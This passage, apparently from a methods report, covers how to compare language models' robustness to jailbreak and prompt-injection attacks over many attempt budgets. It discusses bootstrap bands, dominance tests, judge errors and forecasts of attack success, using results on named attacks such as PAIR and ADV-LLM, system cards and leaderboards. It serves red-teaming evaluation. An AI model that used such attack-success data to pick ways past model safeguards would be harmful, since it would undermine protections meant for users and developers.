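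The evidence is better for the crossing that Feng and colleagues measured between GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B under text augmentation, with the HarmBench judge. Even if the two sets of results came from separate samples of 159 requests, Llama's lead of 9.3 points at one attempt would be about six standard errors, but GPT-4.1-mini's lead of 4.9 points at a thousand attempts would be only about two. The crossing is real only if both leads are real, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for GPT-4.1-mini's lead.

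The *bootstrap* extends this reasoning to whole curves. The tester draws 200 requests at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats, then recomputes both curves and the gap between them. The tester repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the gaps shows how much the result would vary with another sample of similar requests. The tester has to keep each request's results for both models and all budgets together, or the comparison is no longer paired.

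Making more attempts at each request does not replace testing more requests. In one experiment, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* collected 100 answers to each of 50 requests, but it counts this as a single experiment rather than 100 repetitions and makes no claim of statistical significance. The bootstrap also fails when an attack breaks no requests. If none of 200 requests is broken at the first attempt, every redrawn sample also shows 0%, although a true rate of up to about 1.5% would be compatible with the result.

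### A band for the whole curve

A 95% interval for the gap at one budget misses the true gap 5% of the time. An analyst looking for a crossing checks every budget and so has many opportunities to find a gap that does not exist. The intervals should therefore form a *simultaneous band*, which has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at all budgets at once.

Such a band is wider. For two separate samples of 200 requests, at a budget where about half the requests have broken, the single interval extends about 10 points either way. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov band extends about 14 points. A bootstrap band can be narrower where the tester has measured the gap more precisely. In each redrawn sample, the tester divides the change in the gap at every budget by its standard error and records the largest result. If c is the value that 95% of these maxima stay below, the band is

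gap(b) ± c · standard error(b)

c is about 2 for a single budget and would be about 3.5 for 100 unrelated budgets. Neighbouring points on a curve move together, so c normally falls between these values.

Arza and colleagues propose plotting the difference between two distributions with its uncertainty, which they find especially useful when the two are similar. The data establish a crossing if the uncertainty band for the difference between the two curves is entirely above zero at one budget and entirely below zero at another.

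The worked example shows how many requests a tester may need. Suppose a test with 200 requests reproduces the true rates of models A and B exactly. B's lead of 43 points at 100 attempts is about ten standard errors, but A's lead of 5 points at the first attempt is only 1.9 standard errors. The tester can be sure that A does not dominate B, but cannot rule out that B dominates A. The tester would need about 430 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting A's early lead at a single budget chosen in advance.

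If attempts are independent, about 150 requests are enough when the tester continues each attack after its first success. All 100 attempts on a request then help to estimate the chance that the first one succeeds.

### What a dominance test can establish

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that we reject only if the data contradict it clearly enough. The choice of null matters a lot here because failing to reject a claim does not show that it is true. Arza and colleagues repeat a common complaint that a test gives no information when it does not reject its null, which often happens when the quantities being compared are similar.

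In 2003 the economists Garry Barrett and Stephen Donald published tests whose null hypothesis is that one distribution dominates the other. To test whether X dominates Y to first order, the analyst finds d, the largest amount by which X's measured curve rises above Y's. For two separate samples of n requests each, the p-value is roughly

exp(−n · d²)

With 200 requests and measured rates equal to the true ones, the claim that A dominates B has d = 0.43 and a p-value of practically zero, so the test rejects it. The claim that B dominates A is also false, but it has d = 0.05 and a p-value of 0.61, so the test does not reject it. An analyst who took the failure to reject as proof would report that B dominates A and miss the crossing. With the same rates, rejecting that claim would take about 1,200 requests.

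Russell Davidson and Jean-Yves Duclos later tested the opposite null hypothesis, that one distribution does *not* dominate the other. Rejecting it requires convincing evidence that X has the lower success rate at every budget in the range. A simple version of the test divides the gap at each budget by its standard error and rejects only if the smallest result is above 1.64. No correction for the number of budgets is necessary, because every budget has to pass.

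This test cannot establish dominance where the curves are both near zero or both at 100%, so Davidson and Duclos restricted the range. In the same example with 200 requests, a tester who chose the range from 10 to 100 attempts beforehand could conclude that B dominates A within it. A range starting at 6 attempts would fail the test because B's lead over the next few attempts is too small to measure, even though B's true rate is lower from there on.

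| Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows | What a failure to reject shows |
|---|---|---|
| X dominates Y | X does not dominate Y: either Y dominates X or the curves cross | Too little evidence against X's dominance |
| X does not dominate Y | X dominates Y in the range tested | Too little evidence for X's dominance |

The analyst has to reject dominance in both directions to establish a crossing, and reject non-dominance to establish dominance. If the analyst can do neither, the pair is undetermined.

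All these tests treat the requests as a random sample from a larger population. But the people who write a benchmark choose its requests, so a small p-value supports conclusions about further requests of the same kind, not about everything an attacker might ask.

### Tests of near-dominance

The almost-stochastic-order test in the software of Ulmer and colleagues has a more modest aim. Its null hypothesis is that the squared violation ratio of X over Y is at least τ, so a rejection supports near-dominance and nothing stronger. The software estimates the ratio's standard error by bootstrap and, for a test at the 5% level, computes an upper bound:

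upper bound = measured ratio + 1.64 · standard error

X ranks first if this bound is below τ. With a measured ratio of 0.12 and a standard error of 0.06, the bound is 0.22, which is above the recommended τ of 0.2.

Ulmer and colleagues ran simulations in which both samples came from the same distribution. Established tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. The new test gave no more false alarms than the established tests, and its false alarm rate fell as the samples grew. However, when the distributions did differ, the new test missed the difference more often.

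The test assumes that scores come from a bounded range without gaps. Attempt counts don't meet this assumption because they are whole numbers and every unbroken request is counted as stopping just past the horizon. The standard formula also treats the two samples as independent. When both models face the same requests, the tester should resample the requests and keep both models' results for each request together.

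Nitsure and colleagues built similar tests for second-order dominance and for many models at once. For two models, the null hypothesis is that the second-order violation ratio is above a chosen limit. For more than two, they test the differences between the models' average ratios and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of pairs. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so at an overall level of 5% each difference must exceed about 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.6.

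Nitsure and colleagues then merge the pairwise results with a Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. The merged list does not show where the test could not separate two neighbours, so anyone using it for attack effort would want the pairwise results as well. The theory behind these tests again requires bounded scores. It also requires a smooth density, which attempt counts do not have. Nitsure and colleagues prove that the bootstrap is valid for one form of their statistics and leave the quantile-based form to future work.

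The method of Jansen and colleagues looks for the evaluator who is most hostile to a dominance claim. Applied to attack effort, it searches over all utility functions u that never fall and run from 0 at the first attempt to 1 just past the horizon, and it minimises

Σₜ u(t) · [ P(T_X = t) − P(T_Y = t) ]

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. X dominates Y if the minimum is not negative. At a horizon of 100 attempts, the minimum is −0.43 for A over B and −0.05 for B over A, so neither dominates. These minima are the largest violations d from the first test with the sign reversed.

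The analyst may also require every step of u to be at least δ, which means that at least a share δ of attackers has each budget. B dominates A once δ reaches about 0.0014, or 0.14% of attackers at each budget. Jansen and colleagues note that even a very small δ can make their statistical test much more sensitive while hardly changing the order.

That test's null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal. It uses the minimum as its test statistic and randomly reassigns observations between the two competitors to estimate which values would arise by chance. A rejection is therefore good evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence that one dominates, because models whose curves cross also differ. Jansen and colleagues designed the test to compare classifiers over a sample of data sets. For attack effort, requests replace the data sets, and effort has to be comparable across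 requests.

### False successes accumulate

More requests reduce sampling error but do nothing about a judge that makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly counts a harmless answer as a success with probability f, independently each time. The probability of at least one false success in K attempts on a request is

1 − (1 − f)^K

With a false-positive rate of f = 0.1% per attempt and K = 100 attempts, a judge counts about 9.5% of requests as broken even if no attempt worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives an example in which a judge with a 1% error rate counts about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 failed attempts. A judge accurate enough to measure ASR@1 may therefore be too inaccurate to measure ASR@1000.

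If the judge also recognises every real success, the measured unbroken share is the true share multiplied by (1 − f)^N. For model B, a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises the measured success rate from 41% to 47% at 100 attempts, and from 53% to 83% at 1,000. The error distorts the results most at large budgets because it gives even the safest requests some chance of appearing to break, and those requests determine which of two curves ends up higher.

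If the judge's error rate differs between models, their measured curves can cross even when their true curves don't. Suppose a "rambling" model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests on the first attempt and a "terse" model to 15%, and later attempts add no others for either model. The rambling model is then safer at every budget. But it writes more confused text, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its harmless answers as harmful, compared with 0.1% for the terse model.

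| Attempts allowed | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling model, true rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Rambling model, measured rate | 10.5% | 14.4% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| Terse model, true rate | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Terse model, measured rate | 15.1% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 23.1% |

The measured curves cross between attempts 14 and 15. A larger test would only make this false crossing look more certain.

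Real errors are probably less independent than the formula assumes. If the judge misreads only answers to certain requests, it will repeat its mistakes on those requests, and fewer requests will be affected than the formula predicts. The formula shows how large the problem could be, but it doesn't estimate the size for any particular judge.

Confused answers are a source of disagreement between judges. In the experiment where Llama 2, an older open model, gave 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests, a check for refusal phrases counted every request as broken. A trained classifier counted 80%, a language model with detailed grading instructions counted 50%, and an informal review by hand gave about 42%. Some of the answers contained words from the request but made no sense.

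The choice of judge can also reverse the order of models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested three models with the attack PAIR, and two of its judges gave opposite verdicts on Llama 2:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Language model with grading instructions | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 ranks as the least robust model under the first judge and the most robust under the second. Neither ranking is clearly right, because nobody checked the judges against independent labels. The second judge helped guide the attack, and the two judges may have graded different answers. On average across all eight attacks in the study, Vicuna was the least robust model under every judge.

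Checking a judge's error rate directly takes a lot of labelling. To be reasonably sure that f is below 0.1%, a person would have to find no false successes among about 3,000 harmless answers from each model. It takes less work to check only the answer that the judge counted as the first success on each request. With 200 requests, that is at most 200 answers per model. If the success is false, the attack should resume from that attempt. If it doesn't resume, the request is censored there, because an attack that stopped by mistake at attempt 3 might have succeeded at attempt 40.

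### When the attack is weaker on one model

The curve for one attack is only a lower bound on what attackers in general could do, because a better attack may break more requests within the same budget. If every curve were too low by a similar amount, the order of models might stay the same. But the order could be wrong if the attack works close to its best on one model and badly on another.

Feng and colleagues attacked their two target models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, with a version of ADV-LLM that its developers had trained against Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the first target. According to the HarmBench judge, the attack's first attempt succeeded on 68.2% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. Part of that gap may reflect the attack's training rather than greater weakness in Llama, and a version trained against GPT-4.1-mini might have narrowed it.

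One response is *worst-case pooling*, which judges each model by the strongest attack available. This removes the crossing seen under text augmentation. If an attacker can choose the best of the three attacks for each model, GPT-4.1-mini is far safer at one attempt, and attack success is about 100% for both models after a thousand. The curves still cross under text augmentation, but that would not matter to an attacker who can use ADV-LLM instead.

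For their index of image classifiers' robustness, Scionis and colleagues pool attacks more finely, using the smallest alteration that any attack found for each picture. Adding an attack or allowing more queries cannot enlarge these alterations, so it cannot raise the robustness estimate. The team selected combinations of attacks for total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture and compared them with AutoAttack, a widely used standard set of attacks.

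Tripling the query budget hardly changed the order. Of eight rankings across two datasets and four measures of perturbation size, six stayed exactly the same and the other two showed only a tie or small local swaps. The large changes of rank came from varying the permitted perturbation, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under one measure, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two places. Weak attacks therefore do not explain most of the crossings in this study.

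Stronger attacks reversed the ranking of some closely matched classifiers. At the usual alteration size for CIFAR-10 photographs, measured by straight-line distance, AutoAttack left one classifier correct on 70.9% of pictures and another on 70.3%. With the largest combination of attacks, the figures were 70.1% and 70.4%. Those leads of 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points are small enough that chance alone could explain the reversal.

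Because extra queries can only lower a classifier's curve, a tester can sometimes stop early. Scionis and colleagues reject a new classifier without further testing if it does worse under attacks with the fewest queries than an established one does under attacks with the most. In their example, this cut the number of queries by two thirds. The reasoning is sound for that set of attacks, but a new attack might lower the established classifier's curve below the other's. Their set contains only gradient-based attacks, so it may overrate a classifier that hides its gradients from the attacker.

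Pooling several attacks needs more care when the budget is effort. Trying more attacks does not change the size of an alteration, but it does add to the attacker's effort. Suppose the tester runs five attacks and records, for each request, the fewest attempts that any of them needed. The resulting curve describes an attacker who always guesses the right attack in advance. An attacker who cannot guess may need up to five times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. Two models' curves can cross for one of these attackers and not for the other, so the tester should report which attacker the pooled curve describes.

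### Forecasting a crossing beyond the test

A tester who stops at 100 attempts may want to know whether the curves will cross later. Feng and colleagues measured how well their Beta model answers that kind of question. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 for all twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (Their introduction gives 1.25.)

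A simpler baseline, which treats the share of successful attempts on each request as its true θ, had an average error of 12.04 points. It counts a request that survived 100 attempts as unbreakable. But a request with θ = 0.001, which will usually survive 100 attempts, has a 63% chance of breaking within 1,000. The Beta model avoids this mistake because it uses the results on other requests to estimate how many such requests there are likely to be.

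An average error of under two points can still be too large to predict a crossing, which depends on the difference between two forecasts. Text augmentation provides the hardest test:

| ASR@1000 under text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge, predicted | 89.4% | 96.4% |
| HarmBench judge, measured | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT judge, predicted | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT judge, measured | 88.6% | 88.0% |

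Llama was safer at one attempt with both judges. The prediction that GPT-4.1-mini would be safer at a thousand attempts was correct with the HarmBench judge. With the GPT judge, the curves were also predicted to cross, putting GPT-4.1-mini six points ahead, but Llama was still slightly safer at a thousand attempts. The main cause was an error of 6.05 points in the prediction for GPT-4.1-mini, the largest of the twelve errors. That prediction varied by only about 1.7 points across five repetitions, so the error is more likely to come from the shape of the curve than from chance.

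Predictions of ASR@1000 are also more accurate with more data. The average error fell from 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request to 1.3 with 200. It rose from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

Feng and colleagues also derive a confidence interval for the prediction. If the test measured ASR@n and the estimate of α has standard error s, the ends of the 95% interval are

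1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^(α ± 1.96·s)

Suppose a tester measures model B's success rate as 41% at 100 attempts and estimates α as 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01. The interval for the success rate at 1,000 attempts then runs from 51% to 55%. This interval is too narrow for conclusions about requests outside the test, because it includes only the uncertainty in α. If the test used 200 requests, the 41% is itself uncertain by about 7 points either way.

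The interval also doesn't allow for the possibility that the Beta distribution has the wrong shape. This is a particular risk when requests fall into two distinct groups. Suppose half of all requests have a 20% chance of breaking at each attempt and the other half never break. The success rate levels off at 50% well before the hundredth attempt. The best-fitting Beta distribution has an α of about 0.22, and its forecast for a thousand attempts is about 70%. A tester could use this forecast to predict a crossing with a rival model whose curve stays at 60%, but the curves would never cross.

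Adding a share of unbreakable requests, as Feng and colleagues suggest for such cases, fixes this example. But the tester has to know that the hard requests are unbreakable. If each had one chance in 10,000 of breaking per attempt, about one in a hundred would break within 100 attempts, which is easy to miss in a small test. By 10,000 attempts, 63% would have broken. The tester can distinguish such requests from unbreakable ones only by running a longer test.

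## How to report models that cannot be ranked

Even careful testing leaves some pairs of models unranked, but the tester still has to publish a result. Researchers disagree about whether "these two cannot be ranked" is a finding about the models or a way of avoiding an answer. It can be either, depending on the evidence the tester publishes with it.

### A finding or an evasion

Nitsure and colleagues call a single aggregate measure critical for interpreting and communicating results. They have a point, since an official choosing among twelve models is unlikely to read the results of 66 pairwise tests.

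*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains why FAR.AI publishes a list of models ranked by the cost of breaking them. Developers used to describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with the one before it. These comparisons showed whether a model had improved but not whether it was secure by any common standard. FAR.AI also wants governments to be able to write a minimum level of robustness into their purchasing rules.

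Developers have a motive to call a weak model "incomparable" rather than "worse". With a hundred budgets to choose from, they can often find one at which the model happens to do better. The hypothetical model A has a higher attack success rate than model B at 95 of the first 100 budgets, yet its developer could truthfully say that first-order dominance does not rank it below model B.

Jansen and colleagues argue for leaving incomparable pairs unranked. The rule for merging several results into one ranking can determine which model comes first, and even sensible rules behave paradoxically. They connect this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof, published in 1950, that no such rule meets a few modest requirements. They advise against merging results unless the problem itself supplies a way to do it. In their simulation of seven classifiers, 11 of the 21 pairs were incomparable by design,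 so any full ranking of the seven would have contained at least 11 false claims.

Knowing who will use the result resolves much of the disagreement. A minimum standard doesn't require ranking the models that pass, and testers can rank models for a buyer who can describe the expected attackers. For everyone else, testers can report "cannot be ranked" as a finding if they show that each model is safer at some attack budget and report the size of both leads. Without that evidence, "cannot be ranked" may only mean that the test is unfinished.

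### What a missing rank can mean

| Reason for the missing rank | What the tester knows | What could settle the order |
|---|---|---|
| The curves cross | Each model is safer than the other at some budget | Only an assumption about attackers |
| The data are too few | At least one of the leads could be due to chance | More requests or a longer test |
| The models were not on one scale of effort | The attack, the safeguards or the cost of an attempt differed | A test under equal conditions, or a known conversion |

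Only the first row justifies calling two models incomparable. The top two models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, belong in the second row. The testers could establish only that breaking each model costs at least about $14,000. One could be far harder to break than the other, so the result doesn't establish a tie or a crossing.

The third problem seems to be common. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that many robustness tests use uneven computational budgets, which can bias the results. A prompt injection chart in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a related problem. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested other developers' models through public services that may have had some. If they did, the chart understates the Claude models' lead, so this difference does not cast doubt on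 their place at the top. The place of Gemini 3.1 Pro is less certain. Anthropic notes that that model's results are not directly comparable, because it was a target in the competition where the attacks were developed.

### Curves, intervals and diagrams

A plot of both curves at every budget tested is the most useful thing to publish, with a confidence band around the gap between them and a clear endpoint where testing stopped. A logarithmic budget axis keeps the small budgets visible. On a linear axis running to 100 attempts, model A's early lead would occupy the first twentieth of the plot.

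The band also gives a *crossing interval*, which runs from the last budget at which one model is clearly safer to the first at which the other is. Suppose a tester tries 2,000 requests on each of A and B, measures exactly the true rates, and uses a band of three standard errors either way. A is then clearly safer up to 3 attempts and B from 8, so the tester reports a crossing between 3 and 8 attempts. (The true crossing is between 5 and 6.)

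When there are more than two models, a table can show the verdict for every pair. This one applies first-order dominance to the five image classifiers that Risse and colleagues measured, again treating their three alteration sizes as budgets. Each cell describes the classifier in its row.

| | Adversarial | Margin + adv. | Robust-loss | Univ. margin | Standard | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
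| Adversarial | – | crosses | crosses | crosses | dominates | 1 |
| Margin + adversarial | crosses | – | crosses | dominates | dominates | 2 |
| Robust-loss | crosses | crosses | – | dominates | dominates | 2 |
| Universal margin | crosses | dominated | dominated | – | dominates | 1 |
| Standard | dominated | dominated | dominated | dominated | – | 0 |

Two of the four crossings depend on a gap of one percentage point. A table that allowed for sampling error might list those pairs of models as "undetermined".

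A *Hasse diagram* shows the same order as a picture. Safer models are higher up, and a line connects two models if the upper one dominates the lower and no third model comes between them:

```
margin + adversarial     robust-loss     adversarial
             \               /               |
              \             /                |
              universal margin               |
                      \                      |
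                       \                     |
                        standard training ---+
```

Four lines are enough to show six ranked pairs, because a reader can follow a path down through universal margin to standard training. If no downward path connects two models, the rule does not rank them. The diagram cannot show why a line is missing, so the table is still necessary unless the tester connects undetermined pairs with dotted lines.

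Following paths is valid only if the ranking rule is transitive. First- and second-order dominance are transitive, but a fixed cut-off on the squared violation ratio may not be. With a transitive rule, if tests with a joint confidence of 95% show that X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, the tester can conclude that X dominates Z, even if there was too little data for a direct test of X against Z to be conclusive.

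The models with no line leading upwards form the *undominated set*, here the top three. Since a model leaves the set only when another clearly dominates it, a barely tested model can stay in the set for lack of evidence. A buyer can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of test requests per model.

### How counting wins removes incomparability

Nitsure and colleagues merge their pairwise tests with a Borda count, which ranks each model by the number of tests it wins. Applied to the last column of the table, the count puts margin + adversarial training and robust-loss training joint first, adversarial training and universal margin training joint third, and standard training last.

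The list includes rankings that no pairwise comparison supports. Adversarial training appears below the two leaders and level with universal margin, although its curve crosses the curves of all three. It also has the lowest error rate of the five at the smallest alteration, so the best choice for a buyer worried about small alterations appears in joint third place. The count treats a crossing as a win for neither model, so the relative position of two models whose curves cross depends on how many of the remaining models each one dominates.

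Adding weakened copies of a model can change the result, just as it can change the models' relative ranking. Adding two slightly weakened copies of the adversarially trained classifier would give the original three wins and first place.

Jansen and colleagues show the same weakness in a count based on ranks. In their example, one classifier beats another on three of five data sets, and they get 8 and 7 points. A third classifier is then added, which beats both on those three data sets and ranks between them on the other two. The original pair now have 8 and 9 points, so their order has reversed although none of their results changed. The dominance relation used by Jansen and colleagues avoids this by comparing each pair separately.

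### Order changes in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic reports attack success at more than one budget, so its system cards are a good place to look for crossings. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, and after 1 and 200 attempts for attacks on coding and computer use. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 uses the same budgets.

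For Opus 5, Anthropic replaced the Gray Swan benchmark with a new one and reported results after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. It explained that Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the old benchmark, and that the new one separates models better at low attempt counts. The change also reduced the maximum number of attempts from 100 to 15. For coding and computer use, the Opus 5 card reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The share of successful attempts equals ASR@1 if the attempts are interchangeable.

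In each row below, the first system has the lower success rate per attempt but broke in more scenarios. ("Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts.)

| First system / second system | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 / Opus 4.5, computer use | 19.0% / 35.4% | 13 / 12 of 14 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with / without safeguards, computer use | 9.1% / 14.2% | 13 / 12 of 14 |
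| Sonnet 5 / Opus 5, coding with safeguards | 0.09% / 0.18% | 5 / 4 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 with / without safeguards, coding | 0.41% / 0.45% | 11 / 8 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 without / with thinking, computer use | 6.21% / 7.14% | 9 / 7 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 with / without thinking, browser (10 attempts) | 0.93% / 1.01% | 9 / 7 of 129 |

(For the first two rows, Anthropic gives percentages, all of them multiples of one fourteenth.)

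None of these crossings is established, so all six pairs are undetermined. The gaps in the last column are between one and three scenarios. Even if three scenarios broke on Mythos 5 only with safeguards and none only without them, the p-value would be 0.25. A p-value below 5% requires a split of at least six to nil. The first pair is the most suggestive because its gap per attempt is 16 points. Anthropic dismisses as noise one reversal in the Opus 5 card that was caused by a single extra success in 2,800 attempts. But Anthropic's tables bold the best score in each column, with a note that this ignores the margin of error.

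Changing the attacker produced a larger reversal. In the Opus 4.5 card, a single attempt to hijack computer use succeeded 28.4% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71% of the time against Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had withstood every attack with thinking switched on, so Anthropic obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan for the next card. With the new attacker, the success rate fell to 19.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and rose to 35.4% against Opus 4.5.

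This makes it risky to combine figures from different cards. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 against both attackers on a single attempt, but its 20.0% rate in the later card looks far worse than the 0.71% for Opus 4.5 in the earlier one.

Safeguards can also change the order. In a chart of browser attacks that Anthropic published, attacks without safeguards succeed less often against Haiku 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5 (12.0% vs. 13.8%), but with improved safeguards they succeed more often (2.4% vs. 1.9%), though this second gap could be due to chance.

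### What two or three budgets can show

Measuring at two budgets can reveal a crossing if the lead changes between them, but it is rarely enough to rule one out. Because an attack's success rate never falls as the budget grows, model X must be safer than Y throughout the range if X's rate at the largest budget is below Y's rate at the smallest. Opus 5 meets this condition against GPT-5.6 Sol on the new benchmark, with a success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts, compared with 3.1% for Sol after one.

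The comparison between Opus 5 (0.2% after 1 attempt and 2.0% after 15) and Opus 4.8 (0.5% and 5.5%) does not pass, because these figures alone don't rule out the curves crossing between those points. Opus 5 could have reached 2.0% by the second attempt while Opus 4.8 stayed at 0.5% until the fifteenth.

If we also assume that attempts are interchangeable, the curves cannot cross between 1 and 15 attempts, apart from sampling error. Under this assumption, each attempt adds no more to the curve than the one before, so Opus 5 can be at no more than 0.2 · b percent after b attempts. The curve for Opus 4.8 cannot be below the straight line from 0.5% at 1 attempt to 5.5% at 15, which starts higher and climbs faster, by about 0.36 percentage points per attempt. The figures don't show whether the curves cross beyond 15 attempts.

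Assuming that attempts are independent doesn't always help. The invented models C and D meet this assumption, and C is safer at both 1 and 1,000 attempts, but D is safer from 3 to 109 attempts. A tester who published only the results at 1 and 1,000 attempts would hide both crossings.

Testers could avoid most of these problems by publishing more of what they already have. On computer use with thinking and without safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the order of attempts doesn't matter, the chance that N of the 200 attempts in that scenario include a success is

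1 − C(185, N) / C(200, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. For ten attempts this is 55%, and dividing by 14 gives an ASR@10 of 3.9%, between the published 0.54% per attempt and 7.1% at 200. The same calculation works for any model if the tester publishes the number of successes in each scenario. If the attacker learns from its failures, order does matter, and the tester should publish the attempt on which each scenario first broke. Either list would fit in an appendix and give the curve at every budget up to 200.

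### What leaderboards disclose

Scale AI's 2024 leaderboard, *Adversarial Robustness*, shows how forcing models into a strict ranking can overstate the differences between them. It ranks eight models by how many seriously harmful answers they gave to 1,000 prompts written by red-teamers. The top three gave 8, 10 and 13 such answers, with margins of error of 8, 8 and 9. No two of the top six models differ by more than their combined margin, yet each has its own rank. The leaderboard usefully prints the margins, so readers can see this. It gives no results for repeated attempts, so it cannot show whether the models' attack-effort curves cross.

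FORTRESS, a newer benchmark from Scale AI, uses more than 1,010 expert-written prompts and tests whether safeguards block useful answers. This second criterion can also make two models incomparable, since one may resist attacks better while the other refuses fewer harmless requests.

Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* awards gold, silver and bronze medals to the models with the lowest scores. Its separate view for comparing attacks is more informative than the medals for checking whether the models' ranking depends on the attack.

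FAR.AI's ranking by dollars uses a single success threshold of 75%, and another threshold could change the order. The headline figures also assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of reliable attacks by about ten, so the ranking might be different against skilled attackers.

Anthropic's chart for Opus 5 also covers rival developers' models. Within 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, and 30.4% and 43.9% for two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. Outside accounts tend to repeat the attempt budgets a developer publishes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the rates at 1 and 15 attempts, and The Decoder gave the rates for Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100. A developer who publishes a crossing interval can therefore expect at least some readers to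 hear about it.

### A report on models A and B

A short report on two real models would begin with the attack, the requests, the judge and any safeguards, and would give a margin of error for each rate. For A and B, whose curves are known exactly, the rest might read:

> We cannot rank A and B for attackers who make up to 100 attempts per request. A is safer up to 5 attempts, and B is safer from 6 to 100. One attempt succeeds on 5% of requests for A and 10% for B, while 100 attempts succeed on 84% for A and 41% for B. If no attacker makes more than 5 attempts, A dominates B to first order. If none makes more than 8, A still dominates to second order, which assumes that larger budgets are no more common than smaller ones. For any higher limit up to 100, neither model dominates in either sense, but B ranks first if larger budgets are at least as common as smaller ones. If attackers make either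 1 attempt or 100 and every success does equal harm, A is the better choice when fewer than 10.4% of attackers make 100 attempts, and B is better when more do. These results assume that an attempt takes the same effort on both models, and they do not cover attackers who make more than 100 attempts.
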